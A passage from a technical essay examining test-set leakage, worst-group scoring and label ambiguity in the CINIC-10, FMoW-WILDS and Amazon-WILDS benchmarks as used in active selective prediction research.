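If the 30,000 images are a random sample of the test set, about 3,333 are CIFAR-10 training images, 3,333 are CIFAR-10 test images and 23,333 come from ImageNet. The first two counts would vary by only a few dozen between samples. The accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images should be close to 90.46%, because they are a third of the images used to measure the source accuracy. The remaining unknown is t, the accuracy on the training images, which is probably close to 100% after 200 epochs.

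The model gets 21,315 of the 30,000 images right. Subtracting the right answers on 3,333 training images and 3,015 on CIFAR-10 test images leaves 14,967 right answers on 23,333 ImageNet images, which is 64.1%. The true drop would then be 26.3 points instead of 19.4, about a third larger. If t is 98% instead of 100%, the accuracy on the ImageNet images rises only to 64.4%, so the result doesn't depend much on assuming perfect accuracy on the training images.

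The released training script from Google Research (2024) shows no sign that training was stopped when validation accuracy peaked, which would have inflated the 90.46% used for s. The script tracks accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, but it trains for a fixed number of epochs and lowers the learning rate on a fixed schedule.

The shared images affect results more when the model can abstain, because networks tend to be most confident on images they trained on. With no target labels, and with softmax response as the confidence score, the model reaches 90% selective accuracy at 57.43% coverage, which means it accepts 17,229 images and gets about 1,723 of them wrong. The figures below assume that it accepts all the training images and labels them correctly.

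| Images | Number | Accepted | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3,333 | 3,333 | 100% |
| All others | 26,667 | 13,896 | 87.6% |
| Total | 30,000 | 17,229 | 90.0% |

On images the model did not train on, an operator who wanted 90% accuracy would get 87.6% of answers right, with coverage of 52.1%.

The 87.6% still includes CIFAR-10 test images, which are easier than the ImageNet ones. How much they raise the figure depends on how many the model accepts, which Chen and colleagues don't report. If the model accepts 80% of them and gets 98% of those right, then it accepts 48% of the ImageNet images and gets about 85% of those right. To reach 90% accuracy on ImageNet images alone, the operator would have to raise the threshold and accept fewer than 48% of them.

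The effect on AUACC can be even larger. A confidence score that ranked the training images first and everything else in random order would be useless for detecting errors on new images. Yet with the accuracy measured here, its expected AUACC over the whole sample would be about 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a fully random order.

The shared images affect comparisons between methods less than they affect the absolute figures, because all the methods start from the same trained network and benefit roughly equally from images it has already seen. A method could still gain an advantage by forgetting fewer of those images during retraining, which is unrelated to adapting to ImageNet. Keeping the CIFAR-10 training set in the retraining data limits this advantage.

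The overlap also wastes labels, and some selection rules waste more than others. With a budget of 1,000 labels, random selection would use about 111 on images whose labels are already in the training data, another 111 on CIFAR-10 test images, and only 778 on ImageNet images. Rules that pick the least confident predictions mostly avoid the CIFAR-10 images, though they weren't designed to. Some of their advantage over random selection on this benchmark could therefore come from the overlap, and would disappear on a target set with no shared images.

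The score excludes the M human-labelled images because the model has already been given their labels. The same is true of the CIFAR-10 training images, which is a reason to remove them too.

### Are the shared images in the sample?

All of these calculations assume a random sample of the full test set. Chen and colleagues say that they use a subset of 30,000 images, but not how they chose it or whether they removed the CIFAR-10 images first. According to the guide to their released code, *Active Selective Prediction*, users download CINIC-10 by hand and run a command that converts it to TensorFlow's format. The guide doesn't mention a filtering step, but the conversion could still include one.

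The possible procedures lead to quite different conclusions about the 71.05%. The table below assumes 100% accuracy on any training images and 90.46% on any CIFAR-10 test images.

| How the 30,000 images were chosen | Accuracy on ImageNet images | Drop from source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the full test set | 64.1% | 26.3 points |
| At random, after removing CIFAR-10 training images | 68.3% | 22.2 points |
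| At random from the ImageNet images only | 71.05% | 19.4 points |
| First 3,000 files of each class in alphabetical order | 22.7% | 67.8 points |

The last row describes a mistake that is easy to make when cutting down a large folder. The names of the CIFAR-10 files start with "cifar" and ImageNet's synset codes start with "n", so keeping the first files in alphabetical order would take every CIFAR-10 image before any from ImageNet. The published accuracy makes this very unlikely, because a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles would then have been less accurate on similar photographs than the MNIST network was on house numbers.

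The other three rows are plausible, and the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which is correct. PNG compression is lossless, so the CIFAR-10 images in CINIC-10 should match the originals pixel for pixel. Anyone with the converted dataset can check this by running a program to compare 30,000 images with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which wouldn't take long. Until someone publishes that check, it is safest to treat 71.05% as an upper estimate of the network's accuracy on the new photographs.

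### Testing on the ImageNet images alone

The filenames in the original release make the overlap easy to remove. Each name records where the image came from:

- for a CIFAR-10 image, the name gives "cifar-10", the original set (train or test) and the image's position in that set;
- for an ImageNet image, it gives the synset and the number of the original photograph.

Dropping every file whose name starts with "cifar" leaves 70,000 test images, 7,000 per class, all from ImageNet. This matches the experiment Darlow and colleagues proposed, in which the model trains on CIFAR images and is tested on ImageNet images. At an accuracy near 64%, the standard error from sampling is about 0.2 percentage points. To save computing time, researchers can draw 3,000 images per class, for a total of 30,000.

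The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are worth keeping as a separate group because they measure accuracy on unfamiliar images from the model's own domain, using the same files and loading code as the ImageNet images. If accuracy on them differs from the usual CIFAR-10 test accuracy, the likely cause is a processing error, such as a different pixel scale or class order. If accuracy falls only on the ImageNet images, that is much better evidence of domain shift.

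Repackaged copies can lose the information needed for this. One copy on Hugging Face, prepared for experiments in which many computers train a model together, stores only each image and its label. Users of such a copy have to match the pixels against CIFAR-10 or go back to the original files.

An ImageNet-only test set would also fix the labelling experiments, as long as the algorithm selects only from those same images. If CIFAR-10 images were removed only from the final score, the algorithm could still use some of its label budget on them.

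### Models pretrained on ImageNet

Removing the CIFAR-10 images doesn't help if the model was pretrained on ImageNet, as many are before developers fine-tune them on their own data. Such a model may have already seen the target photographs at full resolution, with more detailed labels than the test requires. If it was trained to label a photograph "golden retriever", it needs little further training to label the shrunken version "dog".

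A network trained on ImageNet has this problem even if it has never seen a given test photograph, because it has learned from a huge number of others that the same people collected in the same way. ImageNet is then part of the source data, so CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 no longer measures a shift to an unfamiliar collection.

This second leak probably doesn't affect ASPEST. Chen and colleagues mention ImageNet pretraining for the networks they use on FMoW and DomainNet, a collection of photographs, sketches and paintings, but not for the ResNet-20. The script from Google Research builds the CIFAR-10 network from the image size and the number of classes, and the starting learning rate of 0.1 is typical of training from random weights. Replacing the small network with a stronger pretrained one, a natural way to update the experiment, would introduce the leak.

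How much of the target set leaks into pretraining depends on the version of ImageNet used. CINIC-10 draws on the full database, which has about 14 million images, so pretraining on that version may include nearly all the ImageNet images in CINIC-10. The version most commonly used for pretraining has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, far fewer categories than the full database. It contains only some of CINIC-10's ImageNet images, and the share varies by class. Its categories include over a hundred breeds of dog but no deer, so it probably contains far more of CINIC-10's dog images than of its deer images.

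Researchers can partly address this problem by using the synset in each filename to split the test images into those from the 1,000 pretraining categories and those from other categories, then reporting accuracy on each group. A large gap would suggest that pretraining accounts for some of the accuracy, though the categories may also differ in difficulty. Training from random weights avoids the problem, but it tests a weaker model than most people would deploy.

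Unlabelled exposure is less clear-cut. Active selective prediction gives every method the unlabelled target images anyway, so pretraining on ImageNet photographs without labels is within the rules of the task, as long as every method in the comparison gets the same pretraining. But a network pretrained this way has seen far more images from the target domain than one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so its results measure something different. As with house numbers, exposure is also harder to check for large models trained on web images, because few developers publish a full list of their training images.

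### Duplicates and wrong labels in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10's own training and test sets also overlap slightly. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Some differ only in colour or cropping, so a search for identical files misses them. Barz and Denzler published a corrected test set that replaces the duplicated images with new ones.

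These duplicates raise the source accuracy slightly. If the ResNet-20 gets all 330 or so of them right, its accuracy is 90.1% on the other test images, compared with 90.46% on the full test set. The measured drop to CINIC-10 would then be about a third of a point too large, whereas the shared images can make it up to seven points too small.

CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet part of CINIC-10 may also share photographs, because both came from web searches. Krizhevsky took CIFAR-10 from a larger collection of small images found that way, and ImageNet's creators also searched the web. Any duplicates can't be identified from filenames, so finding them would take an image comparison that tolerates differences in cropping and shrinking, like the one Barz and Denzler used within CIFAR-10.

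Wrong labels are rare in CIFAR-10. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and asked people to check them. The checkers confirmed errors in 0.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images and nearly 6% of ImageNet's validation images. These are minimum estimates, since nobody checked the labels the algorithm did not flag.

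The ImageNet figure doesn't apply directly to CINIC-10. Many ImageNet errors are mix-ups between narrow categories, and a photograph labelled with the wrong breed of dog is still labelled correctly when the class is "dog". Merging categories can also create errors, such as the cows in the deer class.

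## FMoW-WILDS: satellite images from later years and unequally covered regions

Unlike the two previous benchmarks, FMoW-WILDS takes all its satellite images from a single collection and divides them by date. The task is to identify what a building or piece of land is used for. A model trained on images from before 2013 has to classify images from 2016 and 2017, and its official score is its lowest accuracy in any of five world regions.

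### The WILDS project

Koh and colleagues built WILDS because much of the research on domain shift used artificial shifts, such as recolouring MNIST digits or training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Artificial shifts allow controlled experiments, but success on them may not carry over to real shifts. For example, one method they cite made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

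WILDS has ten datasets from real applications, including wildlife photographs from different cameras, tissue slides from different hospitals and online comments that mention different groups of people. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field and set three conditions for including a dataset. The shift had to lower accuracy substantially, it had to resemble one that occurs in practice, and the training data had to cover several domains so that a method could learn what varies between them. Because of the first condition, the size of the accuracy drops partly reflects how the datasets were chosen.

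Every example in WILDS has a domain label as well as a class label. For a tissue slide the domain is the hospital, and for a satellite image it is the year and region. WILDS also fixes the training, validation and test splits, supplies a Python package that loads the data and computes the scores, and keeps a public leaderboard. Developers can tune on a separate out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set with its own shift, so they don't need to use the test set.

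### From a million images to 141,696

The satellite images come from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), which Gordon Christie and colleagues released in 2018. It has over a million images from more than 200 countries. About half are multispectral versions, which record more bands of light than a normal photograph, and the other 523,846 are colour (RGB) images. Each image belongs to one of 62 classes of building or land use, such as shopping mall, road bridge, recreational facility or educational institution.

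The five splits of FMoW-WILDS are much smaller than the 523,846 images that the WILDS overview gives as the dataset's size. That figure is the number of colour images in the original collection.

| Split | Years | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2012 | 76,863 |
| ID validation | 2002–2012 | 11,483 |
| ID test | 2002–2012 | 11,327 |
| OOD validation | 2013–2015 | 19,915 |
| OOD test | 2016–2017 | 22,108 |

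Together they contain 141,696 images, or 27% of the colour images. Koh and colleagues kept the original training, validation and test split, then divided each part by date. Their appendix lists the three periods as 2002–2013, 2013–2016 and 2016–2018, apparently excluding each end year, since elsewhere they reserve 2013 to 2015 for validation and call 2017 the last year of the data.

Most of the missing images are probably recent ones from the original training set, which Koh and colleagues removed because a model tested on later years can't train on images from those years. *OT on the Map* (2026), a study of how much satellite images differ between countries, applies its own date limits to the same collection and finds 152,196 images from 2016 and 2017 in just 25 countries, nearly seven times as many as in the OOD test set.

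Chen and colleagues use the official training and OOD test sets, so their figures of 76,863 and 22,108 images are correct. Other papers describe the dataset differently. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) gives over 340,000 training images from 45 countries and a test set from 17 other countries. The official splits separate years and individual locations, not countries, and 45 and 17 add up to 62, the number of classes, which suggests a mix-up between countries and classes. A reader needs to know which files such a paper's experiments used before comparing its scores with the official ones.

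No location appears in more than one of the training, validation and test parts. The ID and OOD test sets can share locations, however, because both come from the original test images and differ only in date. Some of the difference in accuracy between them therefore comes from seeing the same sites at a later time, so comparing these sets isolates change over time better than comparing unrelated places would.

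### New years and unequal regions

FMoW-WILDS combines the two kinds of shift that WILDS distinguishes. It involves domain generalization over time, because no test year appears in training, and subpopulation shift over regions, because all five regions appear in the training and test sets but in different proportions. The next table combines image counts from *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) with accuracies that Koh and colleagues measured, averaged over three training runs of DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet.

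| Region | Training images | OOD test images | Accuracy, ID test | Accuracy, OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34,816 (45%) | 5,858 (26%) | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Americas | 20,973 (27%) | 8,024 (36%) | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 17,809 (23%) | 4,963 (22%) | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Oceania | 1,641 (2%) | 666 (3%) | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| Africa | 1,582 (2%) | 2,593 (12%) | 69.1% | 32.3% |

Africa has one of the two highest accuracies on the older images and by far the lowest on the newer ones. Its accuracy falls by almost 37 points, while the other regions lose between 3 and 11. If Africa makes up the same share of the ID test set as of the training set, its 69.1% accuracy on the older images is imprecise because it comes from only about 230 images, but chance alone could not produce a fall of that size.

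Most of this is not visible in average accuracy, which falls 6.7 points, from 59.7% on the ID test set to 53.0% on the OOD test set. Without the African images, which make up 12% of the test set, OOD accuracy would be 55.7%, so they account for roughly 2.7 points of the drop.

Accuracy also falls as the test images get further from the training years.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Worst-region accuracy |
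|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 (ID test) | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| 2013–2015 (OOD validation) | 59.5% | 48.9% |
| 2016–2017 (OOD test) | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| 2017 only | 48.1% | not reported |

Koh and colleagues found that the decline was gradual, with no sudden drop when the WorldView-3 satellite began supplying images in 2014. They checked for a drop because the new sensor could have caused the decline.

The number of training images doesn't explain Africa's result either, because Oceania has almost as few as Africa and has the highest accuracy of any region on the OOD test set. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings and infrastructure in Oceania look more like those in the regions with plenty of data, while Africa is more distinctive and may have changed faster. When they replaced half of the training images with newer ones, worst-region accuracy rose to 48.6%. Many of the newer African images must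 therefore be recognisable.

Label shift is another likely cause. In this dataset, recreational facilities are far less common in Africa than in the rest of the world, and single-unit homes are much more common. A model trained mostly on other regions will have learned the wrong class frequencies for Africa. Koh and colleagues found no similarly large change in class frequencies between the years before and after 2013. However, only about 2% of the older training images are African, so a change within Africa would hardly affect the totals. If class frequencies explain much of the fall in accuracy, adjusting the model's probabilities to match the African frequencies would recover some of it without retraining.

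### The official score

Governments and aid organisations can use satellite classification to map population, farming or deforestation, often in places with few other sources of data. A model that works only in well-covered regions is of little use to them. Koh and colleagues therefore use accuracy in the region where a model does worst as the official score, alongside the average. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) explains that the WILDS scoring program ignores a small sixth group of images marked "Other". This group has only four images in the OOD test set, so one error would change its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

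A worst-region score depends on only one region, so a method that gains four points in Africa improves its score by four points even if it loses ten in Europe, as long as Africa remains the worst region. For the DenseNet model, the score is computed from 2,593 images. If the images are independent, its standard error is about 0.9 points, so small differences between methods are hard to interpret.

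Tuning for this score is also difficult. The OOD validation set has only 803 African images, and worst-region accuracy on it is 48.9%, compared with 32.3% on the OOD test set. Choosing the model with the best validation score therefore means choosing it on a much easier version of the problem.

### Methods designed for domain shift

Koh and colleagues tested three training methods that use domain labels:

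- CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features.
- IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalises features for which the best final classifier differs from one domain to another.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss.

None of the three methods beat ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all the training images. Crasto and Rolf later repeated the comparison with a much larger network, the image part of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. In the table, "years" and "regions" are the domains the three methods used in each set of experiments.

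| Training method | DenseNet, years: average | DenseNet, years: worst region | CLIP, regions: average | CLIP, regions: worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 32.3% | 67.1% | 47.6% |
| CORAL | 50.5% | 31.7% | 65.3% | 49.4% |
| IRM | 50.8% | 30.0% | 64.7% | 48.4% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 30.8% | 65.0% | 50.0% |

For the first result, Koh and colleagues used years as the domains, so Group DRO concentrated on the hardest year and gave no special weight to Africa. CORAL and IRM likewise encouraged features to be consistent from year to year. The experiment therefore shows that these methods did not help a model cope with later years, but it is weak evidence about whether they could reduce the gap between regions.

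The tuning results also suggest that the penalties did harm. For both CORAL and IRM, the weakest penalty tried did best on the validation data, and a penalty of zero would have been the same as ordinary training.

With regions as domains, all three methods scored 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than ordinary training in the worst region, but 1.8 to 2.4 points lower on average. One would expect this trade-off from methods that give small regions more influence. The worst-region gains are not much larger than the standard errors, which are around one point for each score. Crasto and Rolf also used a different network, so the change of domains may not be the only reason the ranking differs.

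### What ASPEST measures on these images

Chen and colleagues train on the official training set, measure source accuracy on the ID validation set and use the whole OOD test set as the target. To save computing time, they shrink the images from 224×224 to 96×96 pixels, or 18% of the original pixel count. They reach 46.25% accuracy on the source and 38.01% on the target. Koh and colleagues reached 61.2% and 53.0% on the same two sets with the same type of network, also pretrained on ImageNet.

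Shrinking the images is probably the main reason for the 15-point difference, though training details such as batch size also differ. Suppose an original image is 1,000 pixels wide and each pixel covers half a metre. When the image is shrunk to 224 pixels wide, each pixel covers 2.2 metres, so a car is about two pixels long. At 96 pixels wide, each pixel covers 5.2 metres, and the car is smaller than a pixel. Car parks, playground equipment and markings on sports fields help distinguish one kind of building from another, and much of this detail disappears.

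The drop from source to target is 8.2 points in both cases, so the smaller images lower accuracy without changing the measured effect of the shift. But the ASPEST experiments start from a model that is wrong on more than six images in ten, and many of its errors come from missing detail. A person can use that detail when labelling the full-size image, but it is still missing from the shrunken version on which the network retrains.

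A bigger change is that Chen and colleagues calculate accuracy, coverage and AUACC over all target images together, with no separate figure for any region. An abstaining model can then score well by declining mostly African images. Suppose an operator requires 90% coverage, so the model may decline 2,210 of the 22,108 images. If it picks them all at random from Africa, it answers every image from the other regions but only 383 (15%) of the 2,593 African ones. Based on the regional accuracies from the larger images, its overall accuracy rises from 53.0% to 55.2%, even though it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones within any region.

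Declining those images may be sensible, because the model classifies them poorly and a person could do better. But if nobody has time to look at them, the system produces almost no results for Africa. The combined scores are the same whether or not anyone reviews the declined images.

The combined scores can also hide overconfidence. Suppose the model answers the same share of images in every region, but only 45% of its answers are correct in Africa, compared with 80% elsewhere. Its overall selective accuracy is 76%. An operator who relied on that figure in Africa would overestimate the model's accuracy there by 31 percentage points.

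Reporting coverage and selective accuracy for each region would reveal both problems, and the dataset includes the region labels. The figures would be rough for Oceania, where a model at 20% coverage labels about 133 images. At 70% accuracy on those images, the standard error would be four percentage points.

### Repeated sites and uncertain labels

The original FMoW task was to classify a place from a series of images taken at different times. Koh and colleagues treat each image as a separate example, so the OOD test set can contain several images of one site. A model that misclassifies a school in one image will often misclassify it in another. If every African site had three images and the model were always right on all three or wrong on all three, the standard error of the African accuracy would be about 1.6 points instead of 0.9.

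Repeated sites are a more serious problem for experiments that acquire labels for some of the test images. Chen and colleagues exclude the labelled images from the scores, but not other images of the same sites. A model that learns a stadium's label from a 2016 image can then be credited with recognising the same stadium in 2017. This is reasonable if an operator has several images of each site, but it overstates how much the labels help with new places. Researchers could avoid this by grouping images by site, using the dataset's coordinates, and excluding the whole group once any image in it has a label.

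The labels are harder to assess because they describe what people use a place for, which may not be visible from above. A school and an office block can have similar roofs, and an apartment building may look much like a hotel. Koh and colleagues note that reliable labels for satellite images generally need a check on the ground or an expert, but they give no error rate for this dataset. Images also vary in viewing angle and cloud cover.

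A good model can abstain on an unclear image, but it will answer a clear one confidently and lose credit if the label is wrong. Because AUACC weights confident errors heavily, even a modest number of wrong labels could noticeably lower the model's score. Without an estimate of the label error rate, nobody can say how close to 100% a perfect model would score.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Larger pretrained models have made accuracy much higher. According to Crasto and Rolf, the highest worst-region accuracy on the WILDS leaderboard was 51.8% on 14 November 2025. Their best method reaches 55.8%, compared with 32.3% for the original DenseNet.

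Pretraining alone did little to reduce the difference between regions. With ordinary training, switching from DenseNet to CLIP raises average accuracy by 14 points and worst-region accuracy by 15, so CLIP seems to recognise buildings better everywhere. But the worst region is still almost 20 points below the average, a gap that the official score was meant to expose.

Crasto and Rolf reduce the difference by giving the model each image's coordinates:

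1. CLIP turns the image into a list of features.
2. A location encoder turns the latitude and longitude into a second list. The best version uses GeoCLIP, a network pretrained on photographs from Flickr with known locations.
3. Separate classifiers, one for each region, each predict the class from the image features.
4. The model combines their predictions, giving more weight to regions that its location features mark as similar to this place.

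The model can thus use the European classifier as well as the African one for an image from Morocco. During training, it also predicts the region from the location features, which encourages those features to reflect regional differences. At test time it needs only the coordinates.

| Version with CLIP | Average accuracy | Worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, image only | 67.1% | 47.6% |
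| Regional classifiers and coordinates, no region prediction | 70.0% | 54.0% |
| Regional classifiers and coordinates, with region prediction | 66.6% | 55.8% |

The coordinates appear to help more than the extra prediction task. In another comparison, replacing the location encoder with a simple learned code for each region lowered worst-region accuracy from 55.8% to 51.7%. The region-prediction task raises worst-region accuracy by 1.8 points but lowers average accuracy by 3.4, so the version without it would look better if only average accuracy were reported. The 55.8% is the best score among eight versions of the method, the lowest of which scored 49.1%, so some of its lead may be luck.

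Coordinates give the model information about class frequencies that an image-only model lacks. If single-unit homes are more common in one area, the model can learn to predict them more often there. This is a fair advantage for a satellite operator, who nearly always knows an image's location. However, the 55.8% is not directly comparable with scores from models that use only the image, including those in ASPEST.

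Using CLIP also makes this benchmark a weaker test of generalization to later years, because CLIP dates from 2021 and its pretraining images may include scenes from 2016 and 2017. Only the land-use labels are certain to predate 2013. *StarFT* (2025) proposes a way to fine-tune models like CLIP without making them rely on irrelevant features. It reports better ID and OOD accuracy on this benchmark, but the same caution applies to its OOD result.

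Pretraining on satellite images might help more than pretraining on web photographs, which rarely show buildings from directly above. Crasto and Rolf do not compare CLIP with a model pretrained on satellite images on FMoW. They test SatCLIP, a location encoder pretrained with satellite images, on two other datasets. On both, its best score for the worst group is slightly below GeoCLIP's. Anyone comparing CLIP with such a model on FMoW would first have to check the pretraining data, because FMoW is a large public collection and a model already trained on its later images would have the same unfair advantage as an ImageNet model has on CINIC-10.

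## Amazon-WILDS: star ratings from reviewers the model has not seen

Amazon-WILDS is the only text benchmark of the four. The task is to predict from a product review how many stars, from one to five, the reviewer gave. Each reviewer is a domain, and nobody in the training set appears in the OOD test set. The goal is a model that works consistently well for new users, because companies often train a model on one group of customers and apply it to many others. Unlike the image labels, a star rating records one person's opinion, which limits how accurate any model can be.

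### From Amazon's reviews to five splits

The reviews come from a corpus that Jianmo Ni, Jiacheng Li and Julian McAuley released in 2019. According to the WILDS website, it has no licence, but its creators ask people to use it only for research. The corpus doesn't come with a set task or split, so Koh and colleagues built their own in five steps:

1. They removed reviews with no text, reviews longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and duplicate entries.
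2. They kept the "30-core" of the corpus, the largest set in which every reviewer and every product has at least 30 reviews. Removing a rare product can leave one of its reviewers with fewer than 30, so the pruning has to continue until everything left qualifies.
3. They removed reviews that contained HTML or repeated the text of another review.
4. They drew reviewers at random from those with at least 150 remaining reviews.
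5. They set aside 75 random reviews from each training reviewer for the ID sets, and took 75 from each of the other reviewers for the OOD sets.

| Split | Reviewers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,252 | 245,502 |
| ID validation | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
| ID test | 626 of the training reviewers | 46,950 |
| OOD validation | 1,334 others | 100,050 |
| OOD test | 1,334 others | 100,050 |

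Some of the published figures conflict. One table in the WILDS appendix lists 46,950 reviews from 662 reviewers for the OOD test set, which can't be right because 662 reviewers with 75 reviews each would have written 49,650. The figures above are consistent with 75 reviews per person and add up to the stated total of 539,502. The overview's count of 2,586 reviewers covers the training set and only one of the two OOD sets.

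The main text of the WILDS paper also mentions 5,008 training reviewers, a figure left over from the first version of the dataset, which had 1,000,124 training reviews. The WILDS team's announcement of version 1.1 describes changes that cut training time to under ten hours for most datasets. The smaller training set was probably one of them. Another was the switch from BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, to DistilBERT, a smaller version that is about as accurate and twice as fast. A copy of the release notes at Safety, a software-security company, lists this switch.

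A new reviewer in this benchmark has written at least 150 reviews of fairly popular products, so good results on these reviewers may not carry over to customers who write one or two reviews a year. The dataset also includes each review's headline, product, category and date, but the standard models read only the review text. Adding the headline could make the task too easy, because a headline such as "Five stars" states the rating.

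### The reviewer at the 10th percentile

The official score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The scoring program computes the model's accuracy for each reviewer, sorts the reviewers from lowest to highest accuracy, and takes the accuracy one tenth of the way up. Here is an example with eleven reviewers who each wrote 75 reviews.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
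|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 40 | 48 | 51 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 65 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 53% | 64% | 68% | 72% | 75% | 77% | 80% | 83% | 87% | 92% |

The average accuracy is 71.9%. Reviewer 2 is at the 10th percentile, because the model is less accurate for one of the other ten reviewers and more accurate for nine, so the official score is reviewer 2's accuracy, 53.3%. If the model got nine more of reviewer 1's ratings right, the average would rise by about a point but the score would not change. Getting five more of reviewer 2's ratings right would raise the score to 60%.

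Each person has 75 reviews, so the score of a single training run moves in steps of 1.3 points, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, which they also tried on the satellite images, and with a version that gives the five ratings equal total weight. Ordinary training scored highest at 53.8% and equal weighting lowest at 52.0%, a difference of less than two reviews out of 75. The gap in average accuracy was larger, with 71.9% for ordinary training and 68.6% for equal weighting.

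### Tail reviewers and new reviewers

With ordinary training, the official score is 18.1 points below the average accuracy. Both figures come from the same OOD test set, so the gap shows how much accuracy varies among those reviewers, not the effect of moving to new reviewers. Measuring that effect requires comparing accuracy on the OOD test set with accuracy on the ID test set, which contains other reviews by people in the training set.

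| Version of the dataset | Training reviewers | Average, ID | Average, OOD | 10th percentile, ID | 10th percentile, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with BERT | 5,008 | 74.9% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 56.0% |
| Current, with DistilBERT | 1,252 | 74.7% | 71.9% | 57.3% | 53.8% |

In the current version, average accuracy is 2.8 points lower for new reviewers than for those the model has seen, and accuracy at the 10th percentile is 3.5 points lower. The gap between the average and the 10th percentile is 18.1 points for new reviewers and 17.4 points for familiar ones, so nearly all of it would remain if the model were as accurate for new reviewers as for familiar ones.

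The drop should be small because Koh and colleagues assigned reviewers to the training and OOD sets at random. Both groups should have a similar mix of products and ratings, and words should relate to stars in much the same way. In FMoW-WILDS, by contrast, the test images come from later years. The model's main disadvantage on the Amazon-WILDS OOD set is that it has not learned from other reviews by the same people. The first version of the dataset fits this explanation. It had four times as many training reviewers, and the average drop was only 1.4 points, although the larger model used with it may have contributed. Koh and colleagues also split Amazon reviews by product category and by date, and neither split caused a large drop.

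Part of the variation among reviewers is chance, because 75 reviews is a small sample. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate for everyone, the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still score only 65.4%, which is 6.5 points below the average. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so the 6.5 points can't simply be subtracted from the observed gap of 18.1 points. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, a gap of √(18.1² − 6.5²), or about 17 points, would remain even with unlimited reviews per person.

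Accuracy ranges from 12% for one reviewer to 100% for others. Guessing a rating at random would get about 20% right, so the model's errors on the 12% reviewer seem systematic. A reviewer who writes warmly but rarely gives five stars could produce this result.

### The same words with different stars

The WILDS paper includes a five-star review whose writer calls a pair of shoes decent and praises the material but complains that the colour fades very quickly. Another reviewer gives four stars and complains only that the product tilts forward a little. Someone who read only the text could easily guess both ratings wrong.

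Suppose Ann and Ben both write "Works well, easy to install". Ann gives five stars to anything that works, while Ben saves five stars for products that surprise him and gives this one four. A model that reads only the text must give both reviews the same rating and so gets at least one wrong. A larger network or more training data can't fix this. Koh and colleagues removed repeated texts, so this exact case shouldn't appear in the dataset, but two reviews that differ by a word or two cause the same problem.

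Suppose 60% of reviews are clear, and the best possible text model gets 95% of them right. The other 40% are like Ann's and Ben's. Of these, 55% have five stars, 35% have four and 10% have three, but the text doesn't indicate which. The model does best by predicting five stars for all of them, which is right 55% of the time. Its overall accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 55% = 79%.

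Abstention still works well on this benchmark. The model reaches 95% accuracy at 60% coverage by declining the ambiguous reviews. But even with the best possible confidence score, its AUACC is only 0.91. The formula for the ideal curve, a(1 − ln a), gives 0.98 for a model with accuracy a = 0.79, because it assumes a confidence score can rank every right answer above every wrong one. No score based on the text can do that when the same words come with different ratings. Part of the gap to the ideal curve is therefore due to inconsistent ratings rather than the abstention method.

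These percentages are invented, and the real limit for Amazon-WILDS is unknown. The first version's results are consistent with a limit not far above 75%, since four times as much training data and a larger model raised OOD accuracy by only 1.6 points. They don't prove that the limit is this low, because a much better language model might use clues that BERT and DistilBERT don't use.

### Knowing who wrote the review

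Fine-tuning a model on a reviewer's other reviews removes some of this error. In the first version of their paper, Koh and colleagues chose ten reviewers from the tenth for whom the general model was least accurate, and fine-tuned a separate model for each. Average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 61.4%, although each model had fewer than 1,000 reviews to learn from. Some of the gain may be chance, because they chose reviewers for whom the general model had done badly. Still, it suggests that part of what looks like noise is consistent personal habit.

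The personal models' accuracy was still well below the 73.5% average for all reviewers. Koh and colleagues note that some people may write reviews that don't reveal much about their ratings. If someone describes only what a product does, even a long record of their past reviews may not help much in predicting their ratings.

A few of a reviewer's earlier ratings could help the model adjust for the simplest habit, a preference for certain ratings. Suppose the model gives a review a 55% probability of five stars, 35% of four and 10% of three. In the training data, 60% of ratings are fives and 20% are fours, but this reviewer gives 20% fives and 60% fours, and gives the other ratings at the usual rates. The label-shift correction divides the five-star probability by three and triples the four-star probability. After rescaling, four stars has a probability of 79% and five stars 14%, so the prediction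 changes from five stars to four.

The correction assumes that the reviewer's four-star reviews read like everyone else's, but Ben gives four stars to products that others would give five, so his four-star reviews sound more enthusiastic than usual. A model needs examples of his reviews with their ratings to learn this. Koh and colleagues suggest tailoring predictions to each user as one way to improve performance on the benchmark.

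### Labels from someone other than the author

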